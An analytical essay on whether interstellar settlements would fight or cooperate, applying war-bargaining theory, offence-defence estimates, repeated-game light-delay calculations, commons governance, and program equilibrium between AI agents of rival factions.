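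Deudney's asteroid bombs only have to travel from one orbit to another, but the wars Torres describes would require weapons that work across light years. This puts Torres's premises in tension, because the distances that make settlements hard to police also make them hard to attack. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can't extend much beyond the places a message can reach in three months and an army in six. Mars is well inside that limit, but even Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is far outside it. A conqueror would face the same limit, so an empire that couldn't govern Proxima in peacetime would struggle to rule it after a victory. To gain much, it would probably have to kill or replace the inhabitants.

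### Do strangers have to be enemies?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes nearly every step of Torres's argument. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that designed minds would leave these traits behind. He accepts that ideologies could still clash, but thinks Torres has to show that such clashes would be a major cause of war.

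This is a weak reply to the third and fourth premises, which don't require anyone to be aggressive, because two peaceful settlements can frighten each other into arming. The selection Hanson describes at the frontier might also bring back some of the old drives, since it acts on machines as well as animals.

Ćirković's reply about diversity is better. People who redesign themselves will diverge on Earth too, where their enemies are within easy reach, so if diversity leads to war, staying on Earth won't protect them. He adds that the worst massacres in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Gottlieb also compares settlement with a future in which nobody leaves, and points out that settlers could do dangerous research far from everyone else. Defenders spread around the solar system could also reach more incoming asteroids, and sooner. Gottlieb still suspects that Deudney and Torres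 have found a real problem, and he supports settling space only tentatively.

Ćirković also objects to the weapons mentioned in Torres's paper, some of which could destroy entire galaxies. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns. That seems right, but a war only has to destroy settlements. Tearing apart a planet like Earth takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in roughly a week.

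### Why fight over what you could divide?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though war destroys things they could have kept. His model applies equally to settlements.

Suppose settlements A and B both want a group of stars worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 45 and 75 to war. The width of this range, 30, is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting, so a more destructive war would make the range wider. Changing A's chance of winning moves the range up or down but doesn't remove it.

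Fearon gave three reasons why rational rivals might still fail to agree. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength best and has a reason to exaggerate it. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.9 and B thinks A's chance is 0.5, A demands at least 75 and B offers at most 65. They can't agree if their estimates differ by more than the total cost of war as a share of the prize, which is 0.3 here.

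Light delay makes such mistakes easier. If A observes B from 20 light years away and sends a fleet at half the speed of light, the fleet arrives 60 years after the light left B. If B's industry doubles every 10 years, it will by then be 64 times as large as it looked. Negotiation is also slow, since an offer and its answer take 40 years. But the delay can also discourage war, because a cautious attacker who can't estimate the target's strength may not attack. The uncertainty should shrink once both sides have run out of technology to invent and can measure each other's stars.

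Another cause of war is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Suppose B is growing so fast that in 50 years A would have only a 0.2 chance of winning. B would then concede at most 35. B can promise more today, but A cannot hold it to that promise unless the prospect of later dealings gives B a reason to keep it. A may therefore prefer to fight now for an expected 45. Torres's fourth premise is largely a version of this problem.

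Distance makes it harder for A to check whether B is keeping its promise, and harder to punish B for breaking it. But distance also weakens the case for attacking first, because an attack takes so long to arrive. From 20 light years away, A would have to attack decades before B became dangerous, based on evidence that was already 20 years old.

The remaining cause of war is a prize that rivals can't divide. Fearon doubted that this explained many wars, and light delay barely affects whether a prize can be divided. Rivals can divide billions of stars between them, or even share the light of one. But a few sites may be unique, such as the black hole at the centre of a galaxy. Some demands can't be split either. For example, a settlement that thinks its neighbours are torturing digital minds may not accept a deal that only halves the torture.

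The model also assumes that both sides dislike war. Suppose A enjoys it, so that fighting is worth 20 to A instead of minus 15. A will then accept no less than 80 and B still no less than 25, but there is only 100 to divide. Locusts who love weapons and burning could be rivals of this kind, and better information would not help avoid war with them.

### When precautions look like threats

The spiral of arming in Torres's third premise is a standard idea in the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis described how a state that tries to make itself safer can make other states less safe. He argued that the danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, every state has to arm and be ready to strike first. Peaceful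 states can protect themselves without alarming anyone when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different.

Settlements around different stars would probably struggle to tell each other's weapons from peaceful equipment. A laser that pushes ships towards the next star could also burn a neighbour's habitats. Beren (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, makes the same point about equipment for sending power around a galaxy, which nobody could identify as a weapon until its owners used it to attack someone. According to Jervis, neighbours in this position can still all be secure if defence has the advantage. If it doesn't, they are in the most dangerous of the worlds he describes.

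The offence-defence balance measures this advantage as the amount an attacker must spend to take or destroy something for each unit the defender spends protecting it. Nobody has measured it for war between stars. Ćirković thinks the defender's advantage would be overwhelming but admits that there have been no serious strategic studies. Gwern takes the opposite view in *Colder War*, arguing that mutual deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes would be almost certain.

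Analysts disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even in the orbits that armed forces use today. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that space conflict favours whichever side takes the initiative, though deterrence and arms control could still prevent a war. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to defenders. Distance also helps defenders. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg points out that a missile fired at someone on Mars takes months to arrive, which gives the target time to move.

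### A settlement's first decades

The balance probably changes as a settlement grows. The three-stage model of competition, which runs from Earth to the Sun to the stars, includes a guess that settlers need about 20 years after arrival to build a simple Dyson swarm. Until then they have little except ships and their first factories, and according to the same model, fights between spacecraft would probably favour the attacker strongly. A rival fleet that arrived a few years later with more ships could probably take the system.

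An attack would have to be on its way already, though, to arrive before the settlers' swarm is ready 20 years after they land. If a power 10 light years away reacts only when it sees them land, the news takes 10 years to reach it and even a laser beam takes another 10 to reach the settlers, so the attack arrives just as the swarm is ready. Ships at half the speed of light would arrive too late from any distance above about 7 light years. The main danger to a new settlement therefore comes from anyone who followed the settlers, or who saw them leave and could guess where they were going.

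### A star with a Dyson swarm

Once the swarm exists, the same author guesses that defence costs a fifth as much as attack, and perhaps only a twentieth. If an attacker used its entire swarm, a defender with an equal star would need only 20% of its own, or 5% on the more optimistic figure. These ratios are an opinion, but the author gives several reasons for them:

- The defender has a star's energy and materials at hand, while the attacker has to send everything across light years.
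- An attacker 100 light years away can't know what defences its weapons will meet, and waits another 100 years after they hit to learn whether they worked. It has to send enough to overwhelm anything the defender might have built.
- Replacing damaged collectors is probably cheaper than launching weapons at them.
- Ships hidden outside the system could return and rebuild from the wreckage, so the attacker also has to occupy it.
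- A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest.

The last reason is only partly right. Debris can't give warning of a laser, because the flash from the debris travels no faster than the beam, but it gives some warning of a missile. If a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light hits debris one light day away, the defenders see the flash 2.7 hours before the missile reaches them. At 99% they have about 15 minutes. The author concedes that a laser could destroy an unprepared system without warning, so every system might need permanent surveillance and shielding even if defence has a large advantage.

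A swarm is also a very large target. If an attacker spread the whole output of an equally bright star over a disc as wide as the swarm, the collectors facing it would receive four times as much light from the attacker as from their own star. They might survive by turning edge-on, but if they overheated, a ratio of five to one could be much too high.

Conquest can still be worthwhile despite this ratio. At five to one, a defender using all its resources can hold off five equal stars but not six. If the six need 1,000 years to win, they use 6,000 years' worth of one star's light to gain a star that may shine for billions of years. Defence dominance of this kind therefore protects a settlement much less against an empire than against its equals, unless the empire would find nothing worth having when it arrived.

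### Two galaxies at war

Beren considers a later stage, when two civilisations have each settled a whole galaxy and invented everything there is to invent. One is in the Milky Way and the other is in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Beren, who says he isn't a physicist, discusses three kinds of weapon.

Laser beams give no warning and lose almost no energy between galaxies. His figures for power and energy imply that a whole galaxy's lasers, hitting Earth together, would destroy it in about a millisecond, though he writes 10 microseconds. But attackers have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Astronomers can predict a star's position that far ahead, but not that of a habitat that keeps changing course.

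He may have made the laser sound too easy. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an online critique of his essay, lists nine objections, and the spreading of the beam is one of the three major ones. Beren calculates that a telescope would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun to make out a 1 km region in Andromeda. The same optics apply to focusing a beam, so a spot 300 km wide would need an array about 50 million km across, rather than the thousands of kilometres he suggests. Builders of Dyson swarms might still be able to make one that large, but the correction makes attack harder, which supports his conclusion.

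At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram of a missile carries as much energy as about 28 megatons of TNT. Beren's main argument for defence is that a small push makes such a missile miss, so nobody has to stop it. A sideways push of 100 metres per second, an hour before impact, moves it 360 km. Even if the push came from light pressure alone, it would take less than a millionth of the missile's energy. The missile can steer back, but only until its fuel runs out or a laser blinds its sensors.

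All of this depends on seeing the missile early. For a laser beside the target to push the missile an hour before impact, the defenders must spot it from about 17 light hours away, roughly three times the distance to Pluto. If the missile travels at 99% of the speed of light, that distance grows to more than eight light days. Beren thinks defenders could do this with outposts far beyond the edge of their galaxy, and that attackers would try to hide the missiles by keeping them cold and dark. He expects the defenders to win this contest but doesn't claim certainty.

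Invasion ships are the least likely to succeed. They must carry fuel for braking, and braking points a bright exhaust at the people they are attacking, possibly for thousands of years. When they arrive, they have to build an industry from nothing, while the defenders already have one.

Beren concludes that a civilisation could hardly be wiped out if it had prepared by taking the hydrogen out of its stars and scattering it among billions of habitats on random paths. A war against it would last millions of years, and the attacker would lose more than it could gain. A young civilisation that still kept everything around its stars would be open to a first strike. Beren also makes an exception for attackers who hate their targets enough to ignore their own losses.

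Moving at random would also work between neighbouring stars. An attacker 10 light years away would have to aim using light that left the habitat 10 years earlier, and its laser beam would take another 10 years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by 1 metre per second at the start of those 20 years, it would be about 630,000 km from its predicted position when the beam arrived. Planets can't do this, so people who live on them would be much easier to kill.

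### Destroying what you cannot hold

Defenders who are losing can still keep the invader from gaining anything. Sandberg uses this scorched-earth threat to justify assuming, in his work on races, that nobody can profitably take a site someone else has claimed. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy could scatter its resources into space before the invader took them. If an invader uses up 20 units of resources trying to capture 100, and the defenders scatter all 100, the invader ends up 20 units worse off than if it had not attacked.

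The threat is less convincing if the invader offers terms. Defenders who stand to lose everything might burn it all from spite. But if the invader lets them keep 10, they would lose that 10 by carrying out the threat, and the invader still makes a profit of 70 if they accept. The defenders could make the threat credible by building a system that destroys everything automatically, but it might go off by accident. They would also have to convince invaders who live light years away that the system is real. The threat is useless against an enemy that simply wants the defenders gone, because carrying it out would give the enemy what it wants.

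Ćirković's version of this argument doesn't require turning matter into energy. Defenders could destroy everything in the system except the star, and an invader who only wants a star can find one that nobody defends. Even if settlers had claimed 99% of the Milky Way's stars, more than a billion would still be free. This is a strong argument against wars for plunder while the galaxy is filling up. It gets weaker as the free stars run out, although Ćirković thinks that even then, going after undefended stars in nearby galaxies might make more sense than fighting.

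He also considers wars of religion or ideology, and thinks they would be rare because spreading beliefs by radio takes far fewer resources than sending fleets. This is probably true for believers who want converts, but the argument doesn't apply to those who want unbelievers dead.

### If nobody can take what others hold

Carlsmith distrusts confident claims that defenders would have the advantage, and the physics so far supports his caution. The commenter on his talk who put the chance at about 80% argued that whoever reaches some resources first can protect them using a small fraction of their value. But the same discussion raised two ways this could fail. The most efficient structures might be too large to dodge attacks, so defenders would have to give them up to be safe. Attackers might also find a chain reaction, such as making stars explode, that destroys far more than the resources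 needed to start it. The 80% and the five-to-one ratio are both personal estimates, and neither comes from a worked model of a war.

If settlers can keep what they claim, rivalry lasts only until someone has claimed everything. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* (2026) follows Beren in concluding this, and predicts a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Settlers who were slow or gentle would claim less territory, but strength would matter very little afterwards, so they could use what they had as they liked for as long as it lasted.

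If settlers can't keep what they claim, the contest never ends. Selection would continue far behind the frontier, where Hanson expected settlers' aims to be almost anything, and it would favour whoever fought best, forcing everyone else to keep up. If defence takes a twentieth of the resources that attack does, a settlement can hold off one equal neighbour with 5% of its output, leaving the other 95% for whatever it values. Holding off that neighbour could take all its output if defence needs as many resources as attack.

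## When can rivals keep an agreement across interstellar distances?

Settlements that would otherwise spend everything on defence have a good reason to agree on borders and leave each other alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by grabbing territory, whatever the other does. But neighbours around different stars could deal with each other for millions of years, so each can make its future restraint depend on how the other behaves now.

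Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player who grabs while the other holds back gets a payoff of T (5 here), and the one who holds back gets S (0). Each gets R (3) if both hold back and P (1) if both grab. Suppose both sides hold back until either one grabs, and then both grab in every round after that.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient, or that the game may end before the next round. It makes little mathematical difference which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. The two options are then worth:

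- restraint forever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- grabbing now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A cheat gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, and at δ = 0.5 those later losses have a present value of 2.

### How far a threat can reach

If B breaks an agreement with A, who lives d light years away, A finds out d years later. A's response takes at least another d years to arrive, so B enjoys its higher payoff for 2d years. If each year of delay reduces a payoff's value by a fraction r, then δ = (1 − r)²ᵈ, and the agreement holds out to a distance of

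d = ln 2 / (−2 ln(1 − r))

The response takes longer if A has to send ships. Ships travelling at half the speed of light take 2d years to arrive, so B goes unpunished for 3d years in all.

| Yearly discount | Range if the response travels at light speed | Range if ships respond at half light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 light years | 23 light years |
| 0.1% | 346 light years | 231 light years |
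| 0.01% | 3,470 light years | 2,310 light years |
| 0.001% | 34,700 light years | 23,100 light years |

At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere with a radius of 34 light years contains about 400 star systems, which is a reasonable neighbourhood but a tiny part of the galaxy. An agreement between settlements on opposite edges of the galaxy, 100,000 light years apart, could last only if they discounted future payoffs by less than about one part in 290,000 per year.

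Rival settlers might be able to keep an agreement across very long distances if they didn't care when things happened. They would then only have to allow for the chance that the other side disappears, changes its aims or loses a war to someone else. If that chance were one in a million per year, an agreement could hold across about 350,000 light years. Nobody knows whether any society can be that stable.

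The simplified model has only two players, who notice every violation and never misread one. It also keeps the stakes constant. If the stakes grew by 0.5% a year, a 1% annual discount rate would have the same effect as a rate of about 0.5% with constant stakes, and the range would nearly double.

The model's most important omission is that it doesn't let a cheat keep what it takes. Once retaliation begins, B gets 1 per round, as if it had never grabbed anything, but a settler who takes a star may keep it for billions of years. Suppose the stolen stars raise B's payoff during the later conflict from 1 to 2. The threshold then rises to 2/3, and at a 1% discount the range falls from 34 light years to 20. If they raise it to 3 or more, B does at least as well under punishment as under the agreement, so it will cheat however patient it is.

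### Stable agreements that nobody would choose

Even very patient neighbours may fail to restrain themselves. If each expects the other to grab in every round, grabbing is the best reply however much they value the future.

The general result is the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern of payoffs can be stable as long as each player gets more than the payoff it could guarantee for itself, which is 1 here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a narrower version, in which for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium where the players cooperate in that fraction of the rounds.

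Some of these equilibria are very unfair. If B always restrains itself and A grabs in every second round, A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. B has reason to accept this if any departure from the pattern means that both sides grab forever, because B would then get only 1 per round. The arrangement is stable when δ is at least 0.84, which at a 1% discount rate means neighbours within about 8 light years.

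Neighbours could also enforce a rule that makes all of them worse off. If everyone punished settlements that left their stars unburned, each might keep burning to avoid punishment, as long as burning was slightly better than open conflict. The folk theorem therefore supports Hanson's race about as well as it supports a peaceful division. It shows that cooperation is possible without a ruler, but predicting cooperation would require another reason to expect rivals to reach that equilibrium.

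### Axelrod's tournaments

One possible reason is that cooperative strategies tend to do well against a mix of opponents. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for Tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. He credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating when its opponent defects, cooperating again once its opponent does, and being easy to understand.

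Tit for Tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament is fairly robust, but luck helped. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving programs on modern computers, replaying the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the replays, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The original runner-up came 12th, possibly because of a programming bug. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original field had especially favoured Tit for Tat, and that several less famous entries did well against more varied opponents.

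The tournament also resembles conditions within one solar system more than conditions between stars. Under its announced rules, a match had a 0.346% chance of ending after each move. Two settlements that discount the future by 1% a year would have to be within about two light months of each other to value the next move that highly. The matches averaged 151 moves, which would take about 3,000 years between stars 10 light years apart.

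Forgiveness also shortens the distance over which rivals can keep an agreement. Because Tit for Tat returns to cooperation as soon as its opponent does, a rival can alternate between grabbing and holding back. Deterring this requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, so at a 1% discount rate Tit for Tat works up to 20 light years, compared with 34 for permanent retaliation.

### Mistakes and extortion

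A worse problem with permanent retaliation is that one false alarm ends the peace for good. If each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm, peace between stars 10 light years apart would last about 2,000 years on average. After a false alarm, two Tit for Tat players would instead take turns punishing each other until another mistake either restores peace or makes both grab at once. In the long run, their payoffs average 2.25 per round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are.

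Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that a more generous version, which at these payoffs lets about a third of defections go unpunished, avoids most of this damage. Settlers could probably tolerate that for minor offences, such as a probe straying across a border, but it would be much harder to overlook the loss of a star.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player can also extort the other. By choosing the right probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, a player can make its own long-run gain above 1 three times as large as its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives the extortioner an average of about 3.73 and the victim about 1.91. The victim can refuse, but that lowers its own score as well as the extortioner's.

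Two extortioners do badly against each other, because each waits for the other to give in and both score about 1. In 2013, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied populations in which successful strategies spread, and found that generous strategies replaced extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations. This is encouraging for a crowded region where settlements copy their more successful neighbours. But two settlements that deal only with each other form the smallest possible population, so a strong one might be able to extort a weak one for a very long time.

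### Which parts of a commons survive distance?

Real communities rarely rely on retaliation alone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that users had managed for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In one of her cases, the fishers of Alanya drew lots for their fishing spots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. The conditions were not meant for space, but we can still ask which of them settlers around different stars could meet.

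| Ostrom's condition | Between stars |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Easy for stars, harder for the gas between them |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Easy, since settlements have to govern themselves anyway |
| Users can help change the rules | Possible, but each exchange takes years or centuries |
| Monitoring | Late, and reliable only for large projects |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Very slow |
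| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Not available |
| Outside powers let users organise | Likely, unless someone conquers the region |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | Possible |

An agreement not to build structures such as Dyson swarms around certain stars would be much easier to monitor than an agreement not to launch probes. A Dyson swarm blocks much of a star's light and gives off heat, so neighbours could notice one from a long way off, but they would have little chance of seeing a probe weighing 30 grams.

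Penalties are a bigger problem. In a village, a small fine is enough for a first offence because everyone will be back at the harbour the next day. Between stars 20 light years apart, sending a warning and finding out whether it had worked would take 40 years, so three warnings would take 120.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers a much larger commons, the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Each galaxy would send digital representatives to a congress at the centre. The journey would take up to 55 million years, and the reply up to another 55 million. If the galaxies have a trillion years before cosmic expansion separates them, they can hold roughly 10,000 rounds of talks. Sandberg expects clusters of galaxies to lose contact about ten times sooner, which would leave time for around 900 rounds.

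The congress would struggle to check whether anyone obeyed it. It could send inspectors, but a galaxy's inhabitants could destroy them and claim to have treated them well. Tomasik thinks it would work better for members of every faction to live in each galaxy and watch each other. This is close to Ostrom's nesting of small groups within larger ones. But one faction might wipe out the others in its galaxy. Their allies elsewhere would learn about it millions of years later, if at all, and might not be able to do anything.

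### A launch that happens once

The repeated game describes settlements that already exist and have to live with each other, but it is a poor model of how they acquire their stars. In the scenario 80,000 Hours describes, a burst of self-replicating probes takes most of the territory in a single move that would be hard to undo, so there is no later round in which to punish a rival for breaking an agreement.

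Rivals could try to create more rounds. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, recommends splitting a one-off dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end, so that players can use strategies like Tit for Tat. For example, two powers could agree to settle only the stars within 20 light years, check that both had complied, and then open the next 20. With the payoffs above, a cheat would gain 2 in one stage and lose 2 in every later stage.

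If both sides know which stage is the last, nothing deters cheating in it. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the stage before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage, so the agreement fails from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long experimental games mostly ignore this logic until the last few rounds. Machines might reason more strictly, but they might not know which stage would be the last.

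A more serious difficulty is that a cheat could go further than one extra stage, sending a few probes far beyond the agreed limit and letting them multiply there. By the time anyone noticed, those probes might hold more territory than the agreement covered. Opening space in stages therefore works only if someone can stop, or at least quickly detect, a small launch towards a distant target.

### Settlers who outrun the law

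In *Outrunning the Law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) ask what happens when police chase criminals through space, or when a powerful group tries to restrain a weaker one. They assume that any reasonably large group can use new resources to expand its industry, which makes both escape and expansion fairly easy. On that assumption, competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand everywhere and claim as much as possible.

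Like the pursuit of Hanson's frontier settlers, a chase would probably fail, even with much faster ships. If fugitives leave at 0.99c and the police follow ten years later at 0.999c, the police need 1,100 years to catch up. By then, the fugitives could have dropped probes at stars all along the route.

Sandberg adds that fugitives can escape permanently if they settle so far away that cosmic expansion keeps anyone from following. This would protect only those with a huge lead or extreme speed. In a simplified model of the expansion, fugitives who kept up 99% of the speed of light would need a head start of about 160 million years to stay out of reach of even a light beam. At 99.9999%, they would need about 16,000 years. Most fugitives would be safe simply because anyone who caught them would do so too late to matter.

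Armstrong and colleagues note that the authorities could instead prevent escape through a mass expansion, settling everything first so that fugitives had nowhere to go. But a rival could not tell whether a government was expanding to keep order or to take everything for itself, and would have the same reason to hurry in either case. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the final shape of society in space may well depend on which groups expand first, and in what circumstances.

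### Dividing space before departure

Rivals could instead make the agreement while they are all still in the solar system and build its terms into their probes. Inspectors are then minutes or hours away from the launch sites, and a violation has consequences within the violator's lifetime.

Tomasik suggests two agreements that rival factions could make. They could divide the universe by region, with A sending probes only to the half of the sky above the plane of the galaxy, for example, and B only to the half below. Or they could agree on a single payload and send it everywhere, with instructions to use, for example, half of every star for A's purposes and half for B's. With a shared payload, neither side gains by sending extra copies. Under either agreement, each side would still have to watch for secret probes, whether launched into its own half of the sky or carrying different instructions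 from the shared payload.

The irreversibility that makes retaliation ineffective also discourages late cheating. If settlers can defend what they hold, a faction that decides to cheat 1,000 years after a launch that followed the agreement will find the nearest stars already taken and other probes far ahead on the way to the rest. The agreement may therefore only have to last through the launches, as long as the probes keep following their instructions afterwards.

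That last condition is demanding. Tomasik doubts that complex, learning machines can keep the same goals for billions of years, and expects galaxies that never communicate to develop different goals and perhaps eventually fight. Mistakes in the original terms can be corrected only if probes accept new orders after departure, but such probes could also be ordered to break the agreement. 80,000 Hours lists the rules for instructing automated craft in flight among the open questions. Whether either side could trust the other's probes depends on what commitments can be built into software.

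80,000 Hours suggests that states might find it easier to agree on the distant future than on current disputes such as asteroid mining. Any one state is less likely than humanity to exist in 500 years, so it should care less about what happens then. A government with a 1% chance of disappearing each year would value a claim that yields nothing for 500 years at less than 1% of its face value, so it could give the claim away to look cooperative and lose almost nothing. 80,000 Hours concedes that states may not behave this way in practice.

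I would expect the argument to be stronger for signing than for compliance, though that depends on timing.

Impatience makes it easy for governments to give a promise and also to break it, and the gains at stake will no longer be remote once fast probes become practical. Governments would have to agree on the terms while they hardly care about them, and set up inspections strong enough to hold when they start to care.

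### Who would accept half?

Rivals will divide space in advance only if they prefer a guaranteed share to a contest. Suppose two rivals are equally strong and the winner of a contest gets everything. Whether a sure half is better than an even chance of the whole depends on how the value of a share grows with its size.

| Value of a share x | Sure half | Even chance of everything | Smallest sure share worth accepting |
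|---|---|---|---|
| √x (diminishing returns) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| x (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| x² (increasing returns) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 71% |

Two rivals with diminishing returns can agree on any split between 25:75 and 75:25, which leaves plenty of room for error and hard bargaining. Two rivals with linear returns are indifferent between an even split and a fight. Two rivals with increasing returns each want at least 71%, so they can't agree unless the contest would destroy at least 29% of the prize. Tomasik describes an agent that values a brain by the square of its size, and so would rather gamble on one enormous brain than be sure of one half as large. He thinks such agents are rare. Even an agent like this could make a deal with a rival who has diminishing returns, since 71% and 25% total less than 100%.

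When rivals value resources linearly, as in Fearon's model of war, a deal can save them only what a contest would waste. If Sandberg is right that a race would waste very little, they gain almost nothing by agreeing.

Diminishing returns also make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose a cheat holds everything until the response arrives, and the two sides then fight an even contest. At a 1% yearly discount, rivals who value a share by its square root would keep to an even split if they were up to 27 light years apart. The limit rises to 100 light years for rivals who get 93% of what they want from half the prize (a tenth-root curve). Rivals who value shares linearly would not keep to the split at any distance, because the contest is worth as much to them as the agreement.

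### Do wants run out?

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, takes this idea much further. He begins with foragers whose luck varies. A forager with a big haul gains little from the last of the food, while an unlucky neighbour may need it to survive, so foragers who share outlast those who don't. He argues that well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, that research also brings diminishing returns, and that evolution will favour cooperation among advanced machines as it did among people. Old civilisations would then have no reason to fill a galaxy, which would explain why we don't see any that have.

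The studies he cites give mixed evidence for the first step. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People refuse unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which he counts as greater cooperation. But when the other player can't refuse, people give away a smaller share of larger sums. In some experiments, people also lie more readily for larger rewards. His simulations produce offers of about half or more, but he describes them without giving figures. They also concern sharing between partners, not leaving stars unsettled.

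A civilisation can create more people, so its returns from extra resources need not diminish even if each person's do. If the value of resources to a person is the square root of the amount they have, 100 units are worth 10 to one person. Shared equally among 100 people, they are worth 1 to each and 100 in total. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore values resources nearly linearly, even if each individual is easily satisfied.

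Vallstrom replies that old civilisations evidently aren't utilitarian, since none has come here to relieve suffering. But he assumes that old civilisations exist, which the absence of aliens puts in doubt. He also faces the same objection as Sagan and Newman, that a single exception could fill the galaxy.

### Trades between different aims

Rivals who want different things have more to gain from a deal than rivals who want the same thing. Tomasik imagines an evenly matched struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. Both sides might instead get about 60 from a compromise in which the welfarists remove 60% of suffering wild animals but choose those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that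 large animals don't depend on.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the same reasoning to galaxies. If most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, the Milky Way is more than enough for them. A minority who want as much happiness as possible could have all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one was much smaller than the other. Its companion essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, treats such a compromise as one way to reach a near-best future when only some people have the right values.

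The gains from a deal shrink when both sides have linear values and want the same resources. They may still find something that satisfies both, such as beings who are very happy and very wise. But Forethought thinks the best use of matter on one such view is unlikely to be nearly the best on another. Similar values can make a deal harder. Two people who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

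Forethought also gives a reason to expect linear values to become more common as people get richer. Someone with several wants first satisfies those that have a limit, then spends almost everything on those that don't. The unlimited wants might be altruistic, or they might be for more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival has. An owner of galaxies could therefore bargain like a linear agent even if most of their wants were limited.

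People have a reason to reach agreement before they become enormously rich. Early on, they might settle for a bargain that meets their modest wants, whereas later they would be competing for every additional galaxy. Abundance therefore may not end rivalry.

The most worrying objection to compromise is that bargaining encourages threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. If terrible things count for more than good things of the same size, or take fewer resources to create, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

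Dividing the stars between Alice and Bob would not protect Bob, because Alice could carry out the threat within her own territory, where he could not stop her and might not find out for thousands of years. To prevent this, an agreement made before departure would have to cover what each side may do with its stars as well as who gets them.

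## Would AI systems acting for rival factions compete or cooperate?

If rival factions launch only once, neither can punish the other later for cheating. They may not need to if software acts for them, because each can show the other the exact instructions its software will follow.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what this changes. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a computer program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other as a text file. Suppose two factions face the prisoner's dilemma over the nearby stars, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both hold back, 1 each if both grab, and 5 and 0 if only one grabs. Both submit this program:

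- If the other program is identical to this one, hold back.
- Otherwise, grab.

The programs match, so both factions get 3. If A instead submits any program that grabs, the texts no longer match, so B's program grabs too and A gets 1. Neither faction can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This equilibrium doesn't require the factions to be patient, and distance can't delay retaliation because the retaliation happens in the same move.

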